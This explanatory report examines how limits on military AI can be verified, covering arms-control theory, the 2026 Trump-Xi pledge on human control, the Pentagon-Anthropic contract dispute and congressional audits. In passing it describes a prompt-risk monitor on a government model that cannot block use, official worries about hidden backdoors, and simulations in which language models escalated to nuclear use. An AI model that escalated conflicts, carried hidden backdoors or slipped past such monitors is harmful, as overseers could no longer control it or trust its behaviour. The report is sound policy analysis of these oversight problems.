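# Verifying limits on military AI and detecting hidden military programmes

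## What a limit on military AI leaves to be checked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in systems ranging from drones that steer themselves to software that sorts sensor data and proposes targets to a commander. Governments and legislatures have begun to set limits on such systems, for example by requiring that a person make any major decision to use force. Most of these limits include no way to check compliance. Arms control has decades of experience checking missiles, warships and nuclear material, and some of it applies to AI. How much applies depends on who is checking and what exactly the limit restricts.

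### Who checks whom

Civilian overseers are the legislators, auditors, inspectors general, courts and ministers who supervise their own country's forces. They usually have the strongest claim to inspect those forces, because legislatures approve the funding and auditors have legal authority to request records. But they depend heavily on the records the military files and on knowing what to ask for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), a position paper from an American national laboratory, describes a 2025 recommendation by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office advised the Pentagon to write a framework to guide spending and measure progress on its AI-assisted command network. That advice concerns management, and checking whether a person approves each strike requires different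 records.

A foreign state has no right of entry unless a treaty grants one, but it does have national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that numerous arms control agreements forbid the parties to interfere with each other's national technical means. The draft also says that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. However, a data centre's location does not show what its chips are computing.

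An international body's access depends on its members' consent, and the terms can differ sharply between members. The best-developed case is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets out the rules. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards (the agency's checks) on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary agreements, under which the agency picks sites from a list the state draws up. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use such as submarine propulsion, by arrangement with the agency. The agency's rights are therefore widest over civilian plants and narrowest over armed forces, and no body holds comparable rights over military AI.

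### Four kinds of limit

Four kinds of limit on military AI leave quite different traces. A limit on use governs a decision, for instance by requiring a person to approve each attack. A limit on weapon functions governs what the machine can do, for instance that no drone may select a target and fire without a command. A limit on scale caps the computing used in training a model (the long calculation that sets its internal numbers) or in running it. A limit on numbers caps how many systems a force deploys.

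| Limit on | Before a violation | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Orders, staffing and training of command posts | Very little outside the chain of command | Logs and witnesses, if the owner gives access; damage that looks the same either way |
| Weapon functions | Tests, software versions, sensors and radio links | The weapon's behaviour, such as attacking with its link cut | Captured weapons, their code and stored data |
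| Scale of computing | Chip purchases, buildings, power connections | Power draw, network traffic, records of chip use | Stored records; a finished model that its owner may have copied |
| Numbers deployed | Orders, budgets, factory output | Systems on bases and in exercises | Surplus systems, until the owner hides or scraps them |

The limits on use listed in the table are the hardest to verify. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states cannot verify who holds a technology, they may do better to regulate behaviour and watch its effects. They concede that states can then respond only after the damage is done. The rule that a human must decide is even harder to check this way, because the damage from a strike does not show whether a human approved it.

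Limits on computing, by contrast, leave a good deal to check beforehand, but inspectors have to find a violation before the trained model is copied. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a regime which finds a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Limits on numbers are probably the simplest to check for airframes, but counting airframes does not show what software they carry, and a force can change that software without moving any drones.

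### How sure is a finding?

*Verification* means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a limit it has accepted. If a state has agreed to keep no more than 300 armed drones, each of which must wait for an operator's command before firing, inspectors can verify this by counting the drones and testing their software. A *declaration* is a party's formal statement, made so that others can check it, such as "we hold 300 armed drones at four bases". *Correctness* means that what the declaration states is true, so the four bases do hold 300 drones. *Completeness* means that the declaration omits nothing it should include, so a fifth base with 50 more drones would make it incomplete.

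According to the IAEA, its safeguards once concentrated on nuclear material at declared sites. After undeclared nuclear activities came to light in some states that had accepted full safeguards, the agency began a programme in 1993 to check whether states' declarations were complete as well. This led to a model protocol in 1997, under which states provide more information and give inspectors more access.

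*Detection probability* is the chance that a checker identifies a violation that exists, say a 90% chance of finding at least one altered drone. It combines the chance of picking an altered item with the chance that the test recognises it. For the picking, the IAEA uses a simple approximation for the number of items *n* to examine:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up,

where *N* is the number of items declared, *D* the number of falsified ones the inspector wants to be able to catch, and β the accepted chance of missing them all. Applied to the imagined drones, with *N* = 300 and β = 0.1, an inspector who worries about ten altered drones must examine 62. One who worries about a single altered drone must examine 270. If the software test then recognises an altered drone only half the time, the chance of catching that one drone falls from 90% to 45%, even after 270 examinations.

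That calculation covers only the 300 declared drones. Drones at the fifth base are not counted in *N*, so sampling at the other four cannot find them. A checker can therefore have a high probability of detecting a violation among the declared drones (correctness) but a very low probability of detecting undeclared ones (completeness). A checker who quotes one figure should state which of the two it measures.

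A *false alarm* is a finding that indicates a violation when there is none, such as a test that flags an unaltered drone because of a harmless software patch. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability of its statistical tests at about 1%. At that rate, a checker who runs 500 tests a year on an honest state should expect around five false alarms. Setting a stricter threshold for raising an alarm reduces false alarms but increases missed violations, unless the checker takes more or better measurements.

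Statistics cannot determine how much doubt is tolerable. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk rather than seismologists' figures. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests.

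### What else the inspector learns

Inspections also gave each side a chance to spy, which was partly why the sides haggled over how many to allow. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory on this problem, in which one state might arm and another monitors it. For any deal between them, monitoring must reveal enough that secret arming would probably be detected, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a military advantage worth exploiting.

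The transparency requirement comes down to whether cheating pays. Let λ be the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The deal offers the arming state a reward for compliance worth at most *S*, which it loses in either event. Success would gain it *G*, compared with what it gets under punishment, and the effort costs *k*. Leaving out the discounting of the future, a deal can hold only if

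[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

With the made-up values λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the monitor needs to detect cheating about a third of the time. If the prize, *G*, doubles to 100, the required detection rate rises to 89%. So a weapon that a state can build quickly, or that would shift the balance of power a lot, needs closer monitoring.

The security requirement caps that monitoring. Inspectors at a base may learn how to attack it, or how weak the forces there are. If the monitor would do better by using this knowledge than by keeping the deal, the inspected state has good reason to refuse. If the cap is below the level that transparency requires, no amount of access works for both sides. Without the cap, the theory implies that some deal is always available, however tempting it is to cheat, because the arming state can open up further.

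Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. On their reading, it feared that Washington would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow the regime. Obstruction is therefore weak evidence of a hidden programme. They find the same trade-off in the years between the world wars, when the great powers managed to limit capital ships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces. Their model assumes that a signal of cheating is always right, so it leaves out the false alarms that occur in real verification.

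Their theory concerns rival states. A country's own legislators are not planning to attack its bases, so the ceiling should be higher for them, but a milder version of the worry remains. Each additional person who learns of a weakness might leak it, and officials can cite that risk whether or not it is their real reason for refusing.

Remote monitoring faces the same trade-off. Daley points out that even if a data centre reports only whether it is complying, a series of these reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with power data and satellite images. Better AI would make that analysis easier. He wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, but admits that nobody yet knows whether this can work against a capable state.

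### Telling military from civilian

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain much of why the trade-off is mild for some technologies and ruinous for others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, given what the technology looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low. *Integration* is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. The higher it is, the more each visit reveals about the rest of both.

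They applied this to 24 weapons technologies. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart but fairly isolated, so states could tolerate inspectors in them. Warships are part of many military missions but easy to recognise, so states relied largely on their own intelligence. Verification is difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is also present everywhere. They call this the "dead zone", and put cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since 1970 in it. Of these, only biotechnology got an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspection system and which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a vast scale.

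Drones fall in the dead zone under the paper's coding. Many military models look like commercial ones, and both kinds now do many different jobs. The coding judges drones as a class, though, and a large armed drone with its own ground station is surely easier to recognise than a converted quadcopter.

Limits on a targeting model, meaning software that picks out and ranks possible targets in sensor data, would be even harder to verify. The model is a file, and much of what it does, such as recognising a vehicle in an image, is also useful in civilian work. Telling military from civilian use would require access to the system's inner workings, which may also reveal what the force's sensors can and cannot see. Vaynman and Volpe did not code AI in their data set, but they expect it to fall in the dead zone for roughly these reasons.

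Daley places training clusters, the thousands of linked chips on which developers train large models, between missile silos and biotechnology. An observer can recognise a cluster because it is a big industrial installation that needs power, cooling and scarce chips. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and these uses look much alike from outside. Inspectors would have to tell military runs from civilian ones to check a cap on military runs alone, but not to check a cap on every training run above a certain size. Integration is a problem under both caps, since an inspector still has to enter a building that holds other people's secrets.

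### Can anyone verify military AI at all?

Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control as it stands is not ready for military AI. Nuclear verification, they write, relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. For example, one detector used neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked similar. AI has no equivalent, because methods for reading a neural network's internal workings are not yet good enough for experts everywhere to accept the results as conclusive. They also argue that no one can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that escalate a conflict, and they cite simulations in which language models playing national leaders escalated, sometimes to nuclear use. Those simulations used models that are now well out of date, and role-play is weak evidence about a fielded weapon, but the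 argument about measurement does not depend on them. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biology, where decades of talks failed to produce a formal verification regime.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, even though they deliberately assume difficult conditions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres at little cost, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to govern even that work in detail. They still judge that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. Their proposal combines special hardware that would produce tamper-evident records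 of computations with a jointly controlled data centre that would test those records without exposing their contents. Nobody has built such a system at scale, and Harack and colleagues say that without political will AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, reports Baker's argument that AI verification might become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it concentrates on chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), however, still treats verifying claims about AI systems as an open technical problem.

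The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that anyone can establish how a model will behave in a crisis, while Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verifying what chips in a data centre have computed. Yet Harack and colleagues also rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" degree now and a "limited" one after five years of work. These assessments suggest that limits on use and on weapon functions, which politicians most like to announce, will be hard to verify.

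Disagreement remains over computing. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the computing used for military AI in particular, on the hypothesis that it corresponds more closely to danger there than in AI generally. They don't test this hypothesis, but call for a test. The hypothesis also fits badly with the assumption that algorithms are improving fast, so that a fixed amount of computing yields more capability every year. If that assumption holds, a state could stay under its computing limit, pass every check, and still field the system that the limit was supposed to prevent.

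## Leaders' pledges to keep humans in control

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and American officials afterwards described an understanding that humans will stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Earlier that year, the US Defense Department had given the American public a similar assurance but refused to write it into a contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both pledges limit how militaries use AI, which is very hard to check from outside the chain of command, and outsiders have little evidence beyond officials' statements.

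### The Shenzhen understanding

The fullest account comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC the day after the meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents wanted people to have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI must not be "autonomous for major military actions". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He also said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

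The first commitment requires a person to take part in every military decision that AI makes, but the last requires this only for starting a major operation, after which software could choose targets by itself.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's sentence on AI, as relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentions neither armed forces nor an agreement. Rediff (2026), which set the two accounts side by side, quotes Xinhua in much the same words. At the White House in September, Xi had already spoken of keeping AI under human control, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) records, so his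 repeating the phrase in Shenzhen is weak evidence of a new commitment.

Trump's version differs from both. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails". He was describing an agreement still to come, whereas the Treasury Secretary described one already made. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

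Neither government appears to have published a joint text. They may have one in private, but legislators and other states could not use it to check anything. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* adds that neither side has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have to settle what the words mean, and Bessent's leave a lot of room:

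| Bessent's words | Weakest reading | Strictest reading |
|---|---|---|
| "major military actions" | Starting a war or a large campaign | Any attack that could kill people |
| "involved" | A commander approves a plan, and software then picks the targets | A person examines and approves each target |
| "autonomous" | No person takes part at any stage | No person could stop the attack in time |
| "launched" | The start of an operation only | Every attack within it |

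Suppose a general approves an operation on Monday, and by Friday drones have found and hit 400 targets without further human approval. The general's signature satisfies the understanding on its weakest readings, but on the strictest the force has broken it 400 times. The choice of reading also determines whether a verifier would need to see one signed order or records of all 400 strikes.

The two governments have places to work this out. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An incident channel lets officials ask about something that has already gone wrong, but it gives them no right to see the other side's records. Asked during the visit about sharing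 technology, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead, but any serious monitoring would also require some opening up. Multilateral rules won't fill the gap soon. Mother Jones reports that governments negotiating in Geneva have given themselves two more years to come up with proposals on autonomous weapons.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Xi had already reached a similar understanding with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House said afterwards that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to the Reuters report carried in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Reuters said it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

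This pledge is better drafted than the Shenzhen one. The American government put its wording in writing, the Chinese government matched it, and the statement covers one decision that both sides would recognise. But it still leaves a large gap. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and the warning, the estimate of its reliability and the list of options could all come from software. If the president then gave the order, the pledge would be kept because a human made the decision, even if the software was wrong about everything.

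Outsiders cannot check the 2024 statement either, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. It is still fairly believable, because neither leader has much to gain from handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. But it probably changed little, since both would have kept that decision for themselves anyway. An understanding that covers ordinary military operations, as Bessent's does, creates a real temptation to cheat, because a force could gain in some of those operations from letting software act faster than people can.

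### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The second pledge is domestic, and court papers document it far better than the first. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits Anthropic brought. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was looser than its commercial policy but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

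In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained by email that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" provision.

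When the two sides met on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Department had other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a firm out of sensitive military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label.

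In its quarrel with the supplier, the Department denied wanting to do either of the prohibited things. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials later said that humans make the final decisions in the war with Iran. So the two sides were arguing mainly about whether a contract should bind the Department to these limits or the supplier should take its word.

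The Department has a serious argument for its position. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under attack could hardly do that. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

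#### What the supplier could see

Even if Anthropic had won the argument, it could not have checked how the Department used its model. The ban on autonomous warfare in the old contract already depended on the Department's good faith. Lin found that the usage policy was purely a contractual limit, which the company had no technical means to enforce. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the Department or a main contractor, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version made for national security users, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

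A signed clause still gives an auditor, a court or a whistleblower a text to compare with what the Department did, and it attaches legal consequences to a breach. But the supplier is badly placed to find the breach. An Anthropic executive did raise a question with another software vendor about Claude's part in one operation, and Michael later cited the episode as one of his reasons for distrusting the company.

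Like Anthropic, the Department was being asked to rely on something it could not inspect, because it could not see inside Claude. In his memorandum justifying the label, Michael warned of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than similar AI models, and was arguing instead that it could not trust Anthropic. The Department could at least test each new model before using it and buy from another supplier, while Anthropic had no comparable way to test the Department.

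#### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break. According to its published account, OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes and obtained a term that they will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, operate the safeguards itself and keep its own security-cleared staff involved.

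The weapons term is weaker than it looks because the Department's own policy on autonomous weapons partly defines it. If the Department relaxed that policy, the contract's limit would loosen too, unless a law or regulation prevented it. The arrangements for running the models might matter more, since a supplier that operates its own safeguards could notice things that Anthropic could not. How much it would notice on a classified network depends on details that outsiders cannot examine. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". He runs a rival company and had just lost the Department's business, so neither his verdict nor OpenAI's description settles the matter.

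#### Where the case stands

The Department had labelled Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split. On 27 August Lin struck down one label, finding that it did not fit the statute and that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. On 25 September a federal appeals panel in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority read the second law, which is worded differently, as requiring no finding of malice, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

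Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The litigation concerns how the government may treat a supplier, and nobody has asked a judge to find out whether the Department of War keeps humans involved in its use of force.

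### Why a sincere pledge is weak evidence

Even if every official quoted so far was sincere, their statements are better evidence of what they believe and intend than of what their armed forces do.

Leaders who pledge to keep humans in control of military AI may not know whether their forces are doing so. The most sensitive military work is compartmented, meaning that each programme has its own list of people allowed to know about it, and high rank alone does not put someone on the list. A Treasury Secretary has little reason to be on the lists for weapons programmes, and a spokesman passes on what others have told him. Even a president who knows that a programme exists may not know how a unit has set up its software, or whether an operator approving targets has two minutes or two seconds for each.

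Leaders' pledges also cannot bind their successors. Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. The next American president could abandon an unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi without formally withdrawing from anything. Policy can change even faster inside a department. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy redefined "responsible AI" under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and a later secretary could reverse that just as quickly.

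Honest people can also mean different things by the same words. Parnell ruled out mass surveillance on the ground that it is illegal, but Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law might allow. For example, if analysts used AI to search location data that the government had bought from commercial brokers, a Department lawyer might see a lawful purchase where Anthropic saw mass surveillance. Accounts also differ on which uses Anthropic restricts. On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of press coverage. In Lin's account of the undisputed facts, the company held out over two narrower uses.

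Finally, a government that was cheating would make the same pledge. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* when it costs nothing to send and commits the sender to nothing. How much such a message should move a listener depends on how much likelier an honest government is to send it than a dishonest one. Take some purely illustrative numbers. Before any pledge, an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a state complies with a limit. Every complying state would make the pledge, and so would 95% of cheating ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a state which has made the pledge is complying is

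(0.70 × 1) / (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.71.

The pledge has raised the observer's confidence by one percentage point. Repeating it barely helps. Ten such pledges would bring the figure to about 80% if each were independent evidence, but they wouldn't be, because a government that has lied once will usually repeat the lie. The Soviet Union, for instance, kept denying that it had a biological weapons programme while it was running one.

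In this example, a refusal would reveal far more than a pledge. Every complying state makes the pledge, so a state that refused would expose itself as a cheater, which is why cheaters nearly always make the pledge too. Real refusals are harder to interpret. The Defense Department refused to sign Anthropic's two limits, but a department with no plans to cross them might also refuse, to keep suppliers out of military decisions. If 60% of honest departments and 90% of dishonest ones would refuse such a clause (again, invented figures), a refusal lowers the observer's confidence that the department is honest from 70% to 61%. That is a reason to look more closely, but far from proof of bad faith.

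### The unverified nuclear pledges of 1991–92

The best argument for taking unverified pledges seriously is that the United States and the Soviet Union once removed thousands of nuclear weapons from service on the basis of such pledges. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield or war at sea, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush made this commitment without negotiating a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed them for Russia and added to them. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

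Much of what they promised happened. Bush reported in July 1992 that American forces had finished bringing the ground-based weapons home and taking the naval ones off their ships. Workers dismantled the last American nuclear artillery shells in 2003. By mid-1992, the tactical weapons that the Soviet army had kept in Ukraine, Belarus and the other republics were in Russia. Outsiders had some grounds for believing this because the newly independent governments watched the weapons leave.

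Neither side could verify that the other had kept its pledges, because neither declared how many weapons it had started with or let the other's inspectors watch the warheads being dismantled. Yeltsin had promised to destroy a third of the naval weapons and half of those for air defence. Russia reported in 2000 that it had done so and had nearly finished destroying the army's, but nobody abroad can check those fractions without knowing the original totals. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully kept its commitments, and Moscow replied that they had been gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. The number of tactical warheads Russia still has remains uncertain, with American estimates since then ranging from about 1,000 to 2,000.

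The initiatives worked as well as they did largely because both governments wanted to be rid of the weapons anyway. As the Soviet Union broke up, warheads scattered across several republics endangered Moscow as well as Washington, and nuclear shells had lost most of their purpose once Soviet forces began to leave central Europe. Under Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable deal, if the chance of detection is zero and the other made-up values from the earlier example stay the same, a pledge holds by itself only if the prize for cheating is worth 20 or less, compared with 50 in the example. In 1991 the prize for secretly keeping old artillery shells was small, and guarding them was expensive.

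The gain from breaking a pledge is probably larger with autonomous weapons. A drone that doesn't need an operator's approval can react faster and keep attacking after jamming cuts its radio link. Each side might reasonably suspect the other of wanting these advantages. The precedent therefore supports unverified pledges where both sides' interests already align, such as on human control over nuclear launch, much better than it supports a general promise about military operations.

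### What would make a pledge worth more

A pledge is more informative when it comes with a step that a cheater would be reluctant to take. Suppose 90% of complying states would take such a step but only 30% of cheating ones would. Seeing a state take it would raise an observer's confidence that it is complying from 71% to 88%. Bush's initiative included such a step, because destroyed warheads take time and money to replace. Steps involving software are usually much easier to undo. A state could publicly remove the setting that lets its drones attack without a command, then reinstall it the following week. Retraining operators and reorganising command posts around human approval would be more convincing, since a force that planned to do without that approval would be wasting its money.

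A cheater can sign a precise pledge about as easily as a vague one, so precision adds little to confidence on the day of signing. It helps later, because new evidence can contradict a precise pledge. Almost no discovery could contradict a pledge that humans will stay "involved". But suppose two governments promise that a named officer will approve each strike outside air defence, and that the force will keep the record of the approval for five years. Then a single strike with no record, or one officer who apparently approved 300 targets in ten minutes, would count against the government that made the promise. Publishing the same text in both languages would also stop each government from describing the pledge differently to its own public, as seems to have happened after Shenzhen.

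Access provides evidence that doesn't come from the speaker. If an inspection would catch a cheating force half the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 1% of the time, a clean result would raise confidence that the force is honest from 71% to 83%. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other such access. Domestic oversight should be easier, and some of the evidence already exists. The monitor on Claude Gov was recording risk scores for the military's prompts while Anthropic and the Department argued. Anthropic could not read those scores, but an inspector general with the right clearances could in principle ask for them.

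## What the US Congress and auditors can see of Pentagon AI

Congress pays for the Pentagon's AI and can order the department to account for it, so American legislators have far better access than any foreign inspector. They rely mainly on a list of AI projects, the defence budget, reports on which weapons officials have approved, and test results. Most of this evidence covers what the department is buying, with very little on how units use it.

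### The inventory

In December 2020 Congress gave the Defense Department 120 days to list all its AI activities, with each one's place in the budget, planned funding and outside partners. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's AI office, delivered a list of 685 projects in April 2021.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, then examined how the center had compiled the list. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO reviewed documents, interviewed officials and surveyed 39 organisations across the department. It found no consistent definition of AI and no common method for identifying or tracking it. A companion GAO report on weapon systems attributes 232 of the listed projects to the Army, 215 to the Navy, 80 to the Air Force and Space Force, 33 to the Marine Corps and 125 to other bodies. Research and development accounts paid for 602 projects,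 and procurement accounts paid for the other 83.

The list of 685 projects left out every classified project and anything paid for from operations and maintenance, the account that covers the day-to-day running of the forces. The center had worked from machine-readable budget documents, and the documents for these two categories were not machine-readable. Officials could not estimate how many projects they had missed. Even for the listed projects, the documents often didn't show what the AI did or how much of the money went to it. The department therefore could not say how much it spent on AI or how many of the listed projects were meant for combat.

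This inventory was the Pentagon's own declaration, and the Pentagon called it incomplete. Its correctness is also uncertain, because GAO examined how the list was made but did not check each entry against the software it described.

GAO now records six of its seven recommendations as implemented, but two of them show less progress than that suggests. One asked for a plan to complete the inventory. GAO closed it after the department produced a roadmap at the White House's request, but GAO's update doesn't mention a finished inventory. Another asked for a plan for a shared software platform, which the department has since abandoned. GAO closed that recommendation partly because users had adopted alternatives. The recommendation still open asks the department to define who is responsible for what in AI. In August 2026 officials expected to finish that by April 2027, five years after the audit.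 The responsible office has meanwhile changed its name again, to the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

A newer review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), examines how the Pentagon and other agencies buy AI. Officials told the auditors that they struggled to understand AI costs and to find technical experts to evaluate bids. However, no public audit since 2022 appears to have counted the Pentagon's AI projects again.

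The public sees even less. Under an order Trump signed in 2020, civilian agencies must list their AI uses every year and publish those that are not sensitive. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses. Ending that exemption would be of limited help, because the civilian lists are poor. Only five of the 20 agencies that submitted lists gave comprehensive information on every use, according to FedScoop's report on a GAO audit. But a published list would at least let outsiders who know of a system notice if it had been left out.

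A framework issued under Biden in 2024 required national security agencies to keep a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI uses. Trump revoked it on 5 June 2026 through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum orders a new AI governance policy within 90 days, including reporting requirements, and a classified annex. The policy should match the civilian rules where appropriate, so it may bring back an inventory, but the memorandum does not commit the government to giving Congress a copy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum professes support for civil liberties without meaningfully protecting them.

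### Finding AI in the budget

Budgets can reveal projects that an inventory misses, because even a programme that nobody reports to the AI office needs money. For 2022, the department requested $874 million to support AI directly. In its 2026 request, it gave autonomy its own section for the first time, at $13.4 billion, about 1.4% of the total. For 2027, it requested more than $50 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone.

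None of these figures measures military AI. The 2026 total included aircraft that people fly by remote control, and it left out AI that the forces were buying as part of something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Air Force spends $2 billion on a new missile, including $60 million on software that recognises targets. The budget would show a $2 billion missile, so a legislator who adds up every line with "AI" in its title would miss the $60 million, even though a rule on human control would concern that software.

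The department's accounting rules contribute to the problem. Its information technology budget must include AI, but organisations do not have to report technology embedded in most weapon systems, on the grounds that it is hard to identify in the budget. Only 135 of the 685 projects in the 2021 inventory, about a fifth, appeared in that budget.

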